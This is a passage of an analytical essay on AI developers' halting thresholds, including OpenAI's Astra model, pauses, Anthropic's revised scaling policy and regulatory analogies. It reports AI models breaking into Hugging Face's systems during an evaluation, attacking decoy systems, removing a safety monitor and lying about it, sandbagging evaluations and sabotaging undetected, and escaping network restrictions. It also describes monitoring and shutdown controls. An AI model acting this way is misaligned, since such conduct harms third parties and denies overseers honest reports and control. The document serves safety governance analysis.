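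OpenAI's next framework will be another test. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as models approached or reached its Critical thresholds. If OpenAI replaces its halting rule with safeguards and also broadens Critical, it will be a second example of what happened at Meta. If it only softens the response, or narrows the trigger as Anthropic did, the claim will look weaker. OpenAI may instead rely less on capability thresholds altogether. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and another before external release. It also says the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs more time to meet its standards. Such a pause wouldn't depend on where the company had set a capability threshold.

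## What developers did when a costly threshold was reached

Two companies faced or expected to face a required halt in 2026. OpenAI's Astra model reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic expected its models to reach thresholds that would have required a pause, and it withdrew its promise to pause before any model reached one.

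### Astra from August to September

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It tightened security around the model, for example by isolating test environments and restricting access to networks and tools. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements and continued the work that did.

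OpenAI told the US government that it planned to delay Astra's release, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios wrote that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risk.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave a fuller account. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for doing tasks well, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and began releasing the model two days later.

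| When | What stopped | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the Hugging Face incident in July | Use of frontier models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools | A limited and more secure way of running code, restored "fairly quickly" |
| Two weeks, reported on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra | Smaller-scale work afterwards, under stricter controls |
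| From 7 August | Astra work that didn't meet the new security requirements | Astra work that did |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned run, for later versions of Astra | Smaller-scale training and evaluations |
| Still on hold on 1 September | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run, and preparations to release Astra |

These stops were partial, but OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had still caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August it had yet to move a significant number of workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity to more secure systems. It moved its safety and alignment research first.

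### Whether the halting rule stopped anything

OpenAI never announced a halt to all development of Astra. On 7 August it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, and its framework doesn't treat uncertainty as a crossing. It therefore acted sooner than its rules required, but did less than they would have required for a model that had crossed. By 1 September, when it determined that Astra had crossed, it had already built safeguards that it considered good enough for release, so the halting clause required nothing more.

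This order of events would suit a company that wanted to avoid a halt. If OpenAI had declared Astra Critical on 7 August, it would have had to stop until it had specified the safeguards. It might have done so within days, because the clause requires only a specification. But OpenAI's 2025 framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during the development of a Critical model, and OpenAI was still building some of those weeks later. Making the same declaration after 25 days disrupted the company very little.

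An innocent explanation is also possible, because the tests took time. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both. The dates therefore fit either explanation.

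OpenAI announced its doubt in August, when it could have kept quiet and gone on testing. This is evidence against the less charitable explanation, that the company was determined to avoid the threshold.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has given slightly different accounts of how much this incident, rather than Astra's abilities, led to the two-week pause.

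On 18 August, OpenAI presented the incident and the early evidence about Astra together, as two developments that had made its work on safeguards more urgent. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), reporters were told that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The article also noted that the framework had committed the company to pausing at Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the incident alone, saying it had paused afterward to harden its training infrastructure.

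The timing supports the September account. On 18 August, OpenAI described the pause as already done. If the two weeks were over by then, they began no later than 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. The Astra announcement had narrower effects. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet the new requirements, applied its strictest security to the rest, and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools.

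OpenAI's pause, the best-known of the summer, came just after its agents had attacked someone else's computers, and was probably a response to that attack rather than to a halting threshold. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development for safety reasons.

### Harm from a model below the halting threshold

If a model rated below Critical caused the breach, that would suggest OpenAI's halting threshold was too late. OpenAI said Astra wasn't involved, and Axios reported that another unreleased model caused the breach. OpenAI's August and September posts don't give that model's rating. But Astra was the first model OpenAI designated as Critical, and OpenAI had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The model that broke into Hugging Face therefore had no Critical rating at the time, and because it was unreleased, it may not have had a final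 rating.

A later experiment suggests that a model rated High was capable of this behaviour. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation the agents had been running, and built decoys into the surrounding systems to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, attacked the decoys in 56 percent of tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did.

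A capability threshold can't capture this difference because it measures what a model can do, not what it is inclined to do. The Astra result also needs some caution. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it.

The incident is weaker evidence that OpenAI should have halted earlier. The company had been treating models as High in cybersecurity since February, and a rule to stop at that level would have stopped nearly all its work to avoid a harm that ordinary containment might have prevented. OpenAI's tests after the incident suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. The damage was also far below the framework's definition of severe harm.

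The clearer failure was in the rules about safeguards. OpenAI's framework required protection throughout development only at Critical. At High, it required protection before external release and, for cybersecurity, before large-scale internal use, so agents being tested could fall outside both requirements. OpenAI's monitoring had the same gap, because it focused on internal deployments and the main reinforcement learning runs and left out some other training and testing in which models used tools.

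After the incident, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was rated High, so in practice OpenAI moved one of its development safeguards down from Critical to roughly High. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models. OpenAI had direct evidence that danger could begin below Critical, and it responded by applying a safeguard earlier and leaving the halting threshold unchanged. This fits the argument that developers accept early thresholds when crossing them triggers safeguards rather than a halt.

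The new monitoring also includes a small halting rule. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This trigger is about as early as possible, because the teams are expected to pause without confirming a breach. OpenAI could set it that early because the pause affects one piece of work and may last only an hour or two. The short halt in the worked example was similar, and it was worth triggering as early as the safeguards.

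### Releasing a model at the halting level

OpenAI's rule did not prohibit releasing a Critical model, and OpenAI released Astra with layers of protection. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the same release, OpenAI warned about one of those layers, its monitoring of a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests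 in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor.

The company still decided that the safeguards were sufficient, and it may well have been right. But a halt that ends when safeguards are adequate depends on who judges adequacy, and here the company judged its own safeguards when it had a finished product to sell. A board committee oversees the process, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses these risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

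The quick release is also evidence of how extreme the Critical level was. OpenAI had justified the level by describing a lone actor who could cause a catastrophe, yet it released a model at that level 27 days after first suspecting that the model had reached it. Either preventing a catastrophe depends almost entirely on the safeguards, or the threshold is lower than its wording suggests. If it is lower, the halting threshold was not as close to catastrophe as argued, but the halt was also much less strict than it sounded. For Astra, Critical worked as a safeguard threshold with a somewhat stricter standard.

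### Stops that no threshold required

On 20 September a research model that OpenAI was still training got around the company's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家 of an account that OpenAI published in November. The pause covered these models whatever their ratings, and no model had to cross a capability threshold to trigger it.

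Evidence about a model's behaviour has become another reason to hold work back. In August OpenAI said it wouldn't start its largest run until it had more evidence that its models were aligned, meaning that they behave as intended and respond to human oversight. By the time it released Astra, it also required models to pass an alignment evaluation before anyone inside the company could use them. A developer can't escape these conditions by finding that its model is too weak to be dangerous, as it can with capability thresholds. Incidents are less useful as a trigger, since something has to go wrong first.

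After July, OpenAI also built a system that cuts off a research project's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The system works from the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each project having its own way to shut down.

The promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework hadn't appeared by the end of November. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI reorganised a different document in October, the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. As far as the public can tell, the 2025 rule to halt at Critical still stands. But OpenAI has already met the rule's condition for cybersecurity, at least for models like Astra, by specifying a set of Critical safeguards and releasing a model under them. The rule could still require a halt in biology or AI self-improvement.

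Meanwhile OpenAI has begun to argue for halts that would apply to everyone. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. He would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. No other developer had agreed to this, according to The Vanguard USA. Eight days later, according to the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), OpenAI called on developers to prove that they had adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies wouldn't lose out commercially. A shared halt puts each company at less of a disadvantage than halting alone, because its rivals stop too, so it isn't surprising that a developer would support an earlier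 halt on those terms.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise

Anthropic changed its rule before it had to decide whether to pause work on a model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to describe itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund read this as implying that the company would pause if it couldn't provide the safeguards. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, omits that language.

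The old promise always had an exception, which grew over time. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended this to any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Instead of starting with strong protections that Anthropic might lower if rivals didn't match them, Version 3.0 starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

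Anthropic replaced the pause with a promise to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments. If it decides to go ahead partly because rivals already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

Anthropic used to have two thresholds for AI research. A model crossed the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the company then had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks. The higher one was for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and would have required security that Karnofsky thought Anthropic could reach only by pausing. Version 3.0 has a single threshold, for a model that can compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic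 had already used that measure for the higher threshold.

Anthropic removed the pause but left the threshold that had implied it in place, and it also removed the earlier warning below that threshold. If halting rules were the main reason developers set thresholds late, removing the pause should have allowed Anthropic to set this one earlier.

### When a commitment forces useful work

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky explains that he wanted these policies to act as forcing functions and never saw a voluntary pause as a core aim. He reasons that a company that has publicly said it needs certain protections will work hard to have them in time, if only to avoid embarrassment.

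Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's policy worked for jailbreaks, and that the pressure it created was largely why researchers gave priority to the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate, and it helped that everyone knew the company had committed itself. Later, when someone suggested loosening the classifiers, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report. Karnofsky isn't sure the work was worth the effort, but he doubts it would have happened without something like the policy.

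The results for security were mixed. Some staff believed the standard required that even a skilled employee with authorised access shouldn't be able to steal the model weights, and others thought it required much less. The company concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that this took attention away from duller improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

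The next level up produced almost no urgency. Its goals were so far out of reach that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope that the deadline came late. Karnofsky concludes that a commitment drives useful work when its target is ambitious but achievable. The company had set the original targets by asking what would make the risk low, without checking whether it could meet them.

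OpenAI's experience with Astra fits this fairly well. The company could see how to build the protections it needed and built them within weeks, though doing so set back its research. An early halting threshold would have the same effect only if the developer believed it could meet the conditions for resuming.

Karnofsky argues that the new roadmap will still motivate people, because missing a goal will embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews. He admits that this incentive is weaker than the prospect of having to stop training, and that it is an open question whether the roadmap will be as powerful. His main evidence is that the old policy never made staff sacrifice everything else for safety goals, and that most of its force came from having a declared goal that the leadership supported.

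Karnofsky also responds to people who see a pause as a warning to the world. Nine months after Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, and after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk from weapons was high. If it had paused instead, it would have had little to show a sceptical government. Karnofsky adds that the leader of a race can most credibly offer a draw, so a company that falls behind by pausing may have less influence over the others. He thinks a lone pause could be right in some circumstances, but doesn't trust anyone to specify them in advance.

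OpenAI's pauses later that year are only a partial counterexample to his forecast that no leading company would pause for long under a voluntary policy. They lasted two weeks and 11 days, and both followed incidents. They also did not test his fear that a lone pause would look like a false alarm, since by then the agents had done something anyone could recognise as a problem.

### The pressure not to declare a crossing

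Karnofsky also complains that the promise to pause created "enormous" pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the protections were on track. He saw little public benefit in declaring otherwise when doing so would have badly damaged the company.

Williams and Freund report the same incentive not to declare a crossing, and add that it could mislead people about the risk. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind; keep the promise and use the exception, which would bring a similar temptation to understate the risk; or drop the promise openly and offer more transparency. They prefer the third. Their first reaction to the change was negative, and they still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

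In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it later or quietly changing it just before a release. He doesn't think Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would. But people had relied on the promise, and he thinks the company should face consequences for breaking it. He also expects rivals' behaviour to become an excuse for going ahead whatever the risk.

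There is good evidence that Anthropic let people believe it had made a firmer promise than it had. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a sceptic that the policy's conditions for pausing were "very clear". He has since said he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that Anthropic would never change them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance.

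Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression it gave. He also wanted to make the change well before a model crossed a threshold, since a last-minute revision would have sent other developers a much worse signal. That is a fair point, but the timing doesn't fully separate the revision from the burden of complying, because Anthropic's leaders already saw a reasonable chance of reaching the thresholds within two years.

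### Was a determination bent?

There is no clear proof that any developer reached a costly threshold. Karnofsky's denial is somewhat credible because he was well placed to know and admits to the pressure, but he also led the change that the pressure was supposed to justify.

The most suggestive case is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic placed below the lower threshold for AI research in February 2026 despite its own doubts. It abolished the threshold that same month. thezvi took the Opus 4.6 decision as a sign that Anthropic was already going ahead whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. But crossing the threshold would have required only a written case, not a pause. The episode shows that an ambiguous result can favour the company, but not that fear of a halt produced the result.

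The evidence that Anthropic relaxed its rules is stronger. Hubinger had also pointed to Anthropic's commitment that, by the time it reached its first stronger standard of protection, it would work out what conditions would halt scaling beyond that standard. Anthropic had changed this commitment by the time it adopted the standard in May 2025. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic never clearly defined the protections for the next level. thezvi concludes that Anthropic's requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

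A biased determination would be hard to catch because every judgement in it could be reasonable. Suppose a company has eight ambiguous, independent pieces of evidence and declares a crossing if at least four point that way. If an unbiased assessor reads each piece as a sign of a crossing half the time, the company will declare a crossing about 64 percent of the time. If the assessor leans slightly in the company's favour and reads each piece that way 40 percent of the time, the company will declare one about 41 percent of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, but Karnofsky could similarly be right about each call even if the pressure changed the outcome.

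### How this differs from pressure on drafting

When a company drafts a threshold, it doesn't yet know which model will cross it or when. It can only guess what a halt would cost, and the people who would bear that cost may not be involved in the drafting. When the company later decides whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, the product team has a launch date and the company knows how many weeks a halt would cause it to lose. The pressure to avoid a halt is therefore likely to be much stronger at that point, even if the company drafted its rules in good faith.

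Readers can see a late threshold in the published wording, but a biased judgment about whether a model has reached a threshold makes the model look less capable to the public than it is. Governments and other developers may then base their plans on that false impression, which is why Karnofsky worried about the effect on Anthropic's wider understanding of risk as well as on its own decisions.

Pressure during drafting favors a later threshold, but pressure when a developer applies the threshold to a model can affect several judgments. Anthropic's earlier policy allowed it to deploy a model that was far enough below the threshold, or one that had crossed it if the required safeguards were in place. The company could therefore skew its estimate of the model's capabilities or of its safeguards. OpenAI conceded that Astra had reached the threshold, which gave it more reason to be generous in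 judging the safeguards.

A milder response should ease both kinds of pressure. Karnofsky expects Anthropic's risk reports to be more honest now that no finding in them can trigger a pause. Outside assessors can help only with safeguards and with judging whether a threshold has been crossed, since they won't notice a crossing if the rules set the threshold too late. OpenAI began a trial of such assessors in November with METR and three other organisations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

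## Rules that combine a firm halt with an early warning

People who call for firm halts usually would not have to carry them out. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel and Turing Prize winners, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international "red lines" for AI, with clear, verifiable limits that apply to every advanced developer.

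The best argument for such limits is that outsiders can check them. An inspector can tell from computer logs and power use whether a training run has stopped, but whether safeguards are "adequate" is a matter of judgement. This advantage is much smaller if the halt is partial, as OpenAI's were in 2026, because outsiders then depend on the company to tell them which runs it stopped.

An unconditional halt also leaves less to negotiate. If a developer may continue with safeguards, each time it crosses the threshold there will be an argument about how much protection is enough, and by then the company may have a product to sell. If the rule requires a halt, the company can continue only by denying that it crossed the threshold or by openly abandoning the rule.

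The prospect of a halt can also push a company to prepare. The Carnegie Endowment argues that if-then commitments help developers work out which protections they need and by when. Karnofsky's experience at Anthropic suggests that this works only when the company believes it can build the protections in time.

People who don't bear the losses from a halt also tend to draw the line earlier. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Its 2024 *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposed several red lines, including bans on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help, and on systems that can carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Both lines are well short of OpenAI's Critical level. The scientists could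 be strict because none of them had to stop a product, but their lines show that a halting threshold doesn't have to be near-catastrophic.

### A strict rule that a regulator avoided using

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list air pollutants that could cause death or serious illness. Once the EPA had listed a pollutant, it had about a year to limit emissions to a level with "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". Scientists often can't identify a completely safe dose of a substance that causes cancer, so on one reading the EPA would have had to ban emissions of such substances altogether and close whole industries. Over the next twenty years it listed eight pollutants and issued standards for seven.

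In 1990 Congress wrote a list of 189 pollutants into the law and replaced the single strict response with two steps. Large polluters first had to match the cleanest plants in their industry, which for existing plants usually meant doing at least as well as the average of the best 12 percent. Within eight years of setting each standard, the EPA had to check how much risk remained and tighten the limits if necessary.

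This looks like what the argument about AI developers predicts, but the EPA is a regulator and wouldn't have lost money by closing a factory. A costly response can therefore delay the setting of a threshold even when someone else would pay for it, because the people in charge still have to defend the decision to industry, courts and politicians.

The history is weaker evidence than the jump from eight to 189 suggests. The EPA also lacked good data on many pollutants. In 1990 Congress changed both who wrote the list and what response a listing required, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Under the new system, the EPA still missed many of its deadlines for checking the remaining risk.

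### Why reactors can stop early

A firm halt can also come early, as it does in nuclear power. US reactors have safety limits, which protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down and can't restart it without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commission also requires operators to set automatic shutdowns, called trips, so that they correct a problem before the reactor reaches a safety limit.

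In a typical Westinghouse pressurised-water reactor, the cooling system normally runs at about 2,235 pounds per square inch. The reactor shuts down automatically at about 2,385, and the safety limit is 2,735. The shutdown therefore comes 30 percent of the way from normal pressure to the limit.

Operators can accept this because they usually lose only a few days of output in a trip. Other power stations supply the electricity in the meantime, and the operator doesn't fall permanently behind its competitors. Trips are also a normal part of running a reactor. In the early 1980s a typical US reactor had several unplanned trips a year, and the industry has since reduced that to fewer than one.

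The operator can't raise the setting to avoid trips without the regulator's approval. A reactor with more than three unplanned trips in 7,000 hours of operation also gets extra scrutiny, so the operator has a good reason to fix the causes.

Engineers know how quickly pressure rises and how wrong a gauge might be, so they can calculate how much margin they need. AI developers know much less about how far a test score is from real danger. Unlike a pressure gauge, an AI model might also give a low reading on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do this on evaluations without being detected.

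### What each design changes

In the cost-loss rule, the break-even probability is C / (r × L), where C is the cost of the halt, r is the share of the risk it removes, and L is the possible loss. The table starts from the original example, where this probability was 0.10, and assumes, for illustration, that the halt lasts six months, its cost is proportional to its length, and the risk doubles every four months.

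| Design | What it changes | Break-even probability without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold below the halting threshold | C falls because the halt is shorter | 0.10 | 0.033 |
| Two-hour automatic stop instead of a six-month halt | C falls a lot, but so does r | 0.10 | 0.0005 |
| Outsiders decide | L includes harm to everyone | Never halts | 0.10 |
| Rivals halt too | C falls and r rises | 0.20 | 0.03 |
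| Development stops unless the developer shows it is safe | Which estimate of the probability counts | 0.40 | 0.025 |

### An alert below the halting threshold

An alert threshold gives the developer time to build protections before it has to stop. Suppose the protections take six months to build, and the alert comes four months before the model reaches the halting threshold. The halt then lasts two months instead of six and costs 33 units, so it is worthwhile at a probability of 0.033. The developer can justify halting about six months earlier than it could without the alert, but it also has to pay for preparation it may not need.

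A developer can avoid a halt altogether only if the margin between the alert and the halt covers the time needed to run the next test, interpret it and build protections. If these take two months, one month and six months, the alert has to come nine months before the halting threshold is reached. If the risk doubles every four months, the alert must be set at about a fifth of the halting probability, or 0.021 for a halt at 0.10.

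This margin is too small if progress speeds up. If the risk doubles every two months, the same nine months require an alert at about 0.004. Progress may already be speeding up. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier.

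Capabilities can also jump between tests. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. It concludes that a model's risks could plausibly change over an increase of threefold or less, which is smaller than the fourfold gap Anthropic originally planned between its tests.

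An alert threshold should be easy for a developer to accept, since crossing it leads only to preparation. But the developer can respond to an alert by writing a plan and doing little else. Publishing the date of each alert, and the protections the developer had finished three months later, would make such a weak response much easier to notice.

### Short automatic stops

A two-hour stop costs so little that a developer can trigger it on very weak evidence. If six months of halting costs 100 units, two hours costs about 0.05, even if the whole company stops. Even if the stop removes only a tenth of the risk, it is worthwhile when the probability of real danger is above about one in 2,200, so the company could accept more than 2,000 false alarms for every real one.

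OpenAI has built much of the technology for this. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November to cut off research jobs. Each job gets an identification number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor decides to stop the job, Control Room rejects its later requests. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests.

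If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests. Many nuclear reactors work similarly, with electromagnets holding up control rods that drop and stop the reaction if the power fails. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI applied this rule to its frontier research first and planned to extend it to other research within days.

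US agencies have recommended similar measures. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes guidance from October 2026 for companies that train and test highly capable AI agents. The guidance recommends policies for shutting agents down when they do something unintended, when controls fail, or when someone tampers with a monitor. It also recommends checking that monitors, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting the agents.

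These stops help only with dangers that a monitor can detect while the model is running. They do little against a thief who already has the weights, or a customer who combines harmless-looking answers into a weapon. They also respond to what a model does rather than what it could do, so they can't replace a capability threshold.

A short stop can also reveal a problem that takes much longer to fix. The Insider reports that a monitor found the September incident that led to OpenAI's 11-day pause. OpenAI resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. Nobody outside the company had to approve the restart, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would have to approve restarting a reactor that had exceeded a safety limit.

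Developers can also schedule a wait whether or not they find any danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait. A company knows the cost of such a halt in advance and has no reason to understate how dangerous the model is. But it has a reason to understate how much better the model is than the last one, or to release many improvements that are each too small to trigger the wait.

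### Thresholds and determinations by outsiders

In the earlier example, a developer that counted only a tenth of the loss would never halt, while an outsider who counted all of it would halt at 0.10. This is the strongest reason to take the decision away from the developer, but it holds only if the outsider also gives proper weight to the cost of halting. A regulator that ignored that cost would halt too often, and one that feared a political fight might, like the EPA, hardly use its power.

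Outsiders could set the threshold, decide whether a model has crossed it, or order the halt. Most current proposals give them only some of these roles. Amodei wants evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access", who could see test results and internal discussions before the company settles on an interpretation. They would make it much harder for a company to declare a model safe when the evidence is ambiguous, but wouldn't help if the company had set a threshold that no model was likely to reach.

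This would partly meet the request in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) for a way to hold developers accountable when they wrongly classify a dangerous model as safe. Without outside access, people might learn about the mistake only after someone has used the model to cause harm.

Amodei has also called for a government agency that can block or withdraw models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he compares the agency to the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they enter service. He rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but WPXI reports that he supports blocking the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He therefore accepts a firm halt if it is conditional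 and applies to everyone.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules". He asks Congress for mandatory national requirements and endorses a California bill that would create a process for approving independent assessors. He also says safety should come first if a company can't meet certain safety standards without slowing down.

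An outside review is less useful if nobody can see its standards. The White House has asked developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, but doesn't plan to publish details of how it assesses them. According to Semafor's *View: The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, AI safety advocates have criticised the secrecy. The columnist concedes that governments don't approve medicines or test cars in secret, but argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe and that the real purpose is to give the government advance notice. Advance notice is a reasonable use of the 30 days, but it isn't a halting rule. A review before release also comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal use.

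### Halts that depend on rivals

A developer that halts alone loses its place in the race, and its rivals' models remain as dangerous as before. In the earlier example, half of the risk came from rivals, so halting alone was worthwhile only above 0.20. Suppose that 70 of the 100 units a developer loses by halting alone come from falling behind rivals. If everyone halts, it loses only 30 units and the halt removes all the risk, so halting is worthwhile above 0.03, a threshold reached about 11 months earlier.

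OpenAI's call for shared limits rests on this reasoning. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the company complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and cites the "real competitive cost" of its September pause. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that developers would agree in advance on the monitoring improvements needed before crossing each threshold.

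Rivals would need a measure they could all check. OpenAI has published its models' progress on perplexity, the measure it prefers. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Pachocki, who made the original proposal, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a company could stay below an agreed perplexity limit and still make its models much more capable.

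Conditional promises can also fail to produce a halt. If two companies each promise to halt if the other does, both can keep their promises without ever halting. One has to go first, or an outside event has to trigger both halts at once. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027. Such a body could choose that event. OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

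A company with a clear lead could be the first to hold back with less to lose. thezvi suggests that Anthropic, which he thought was ahead in September 2026, should hold back its next large models until the end of the year unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. Anthropic would lose little, because it could resume as soon as a rival moved, and rivals' releases are public. But this promise covers only releases, and it expires when a rival does something risky, which may be when restraint matters most.

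On 30 November Anthropic took a greater risk by announcing that it would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. The delay didn't depend on its rivals doing the same. Amodei called the six weeks "substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 percent that day. One day's price is weak evidence, and other news may have affected it, but investors evidently didn't think the delay would ruin the company. A short halt by one developer may harm it less than developers fear.

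### Stopping unless the safety case is accepted

Most halting rules let development continue until someone shows that a model has crossed the threshold. Reversing this default requires developers to stop until they show that continuing is safe. IDAIS argued in 2024 that developers should have to show convincingly that they won't cross a red line.

When the risk is uncertain, the choice of default can greatly change when a developer halts. Suppose the cost-loss rule calls for halting at a probability of 0.10, but the developer's best estimate could be four times too high or too low. Under an ordinary rule, it halts only when the lowest plausible figure reaches 0.10, at a best estimate of 0.40. Under a reversed default, it halts when the highest plausible figure reaches 0.10, at a best estimate of 0.025. These best estimates differ by a factor of 16, or 16 months if the risk doubles every four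 months, even though the costs and the possible loss are the same in both cases.

In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company said that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives a fuller account of the procedure:

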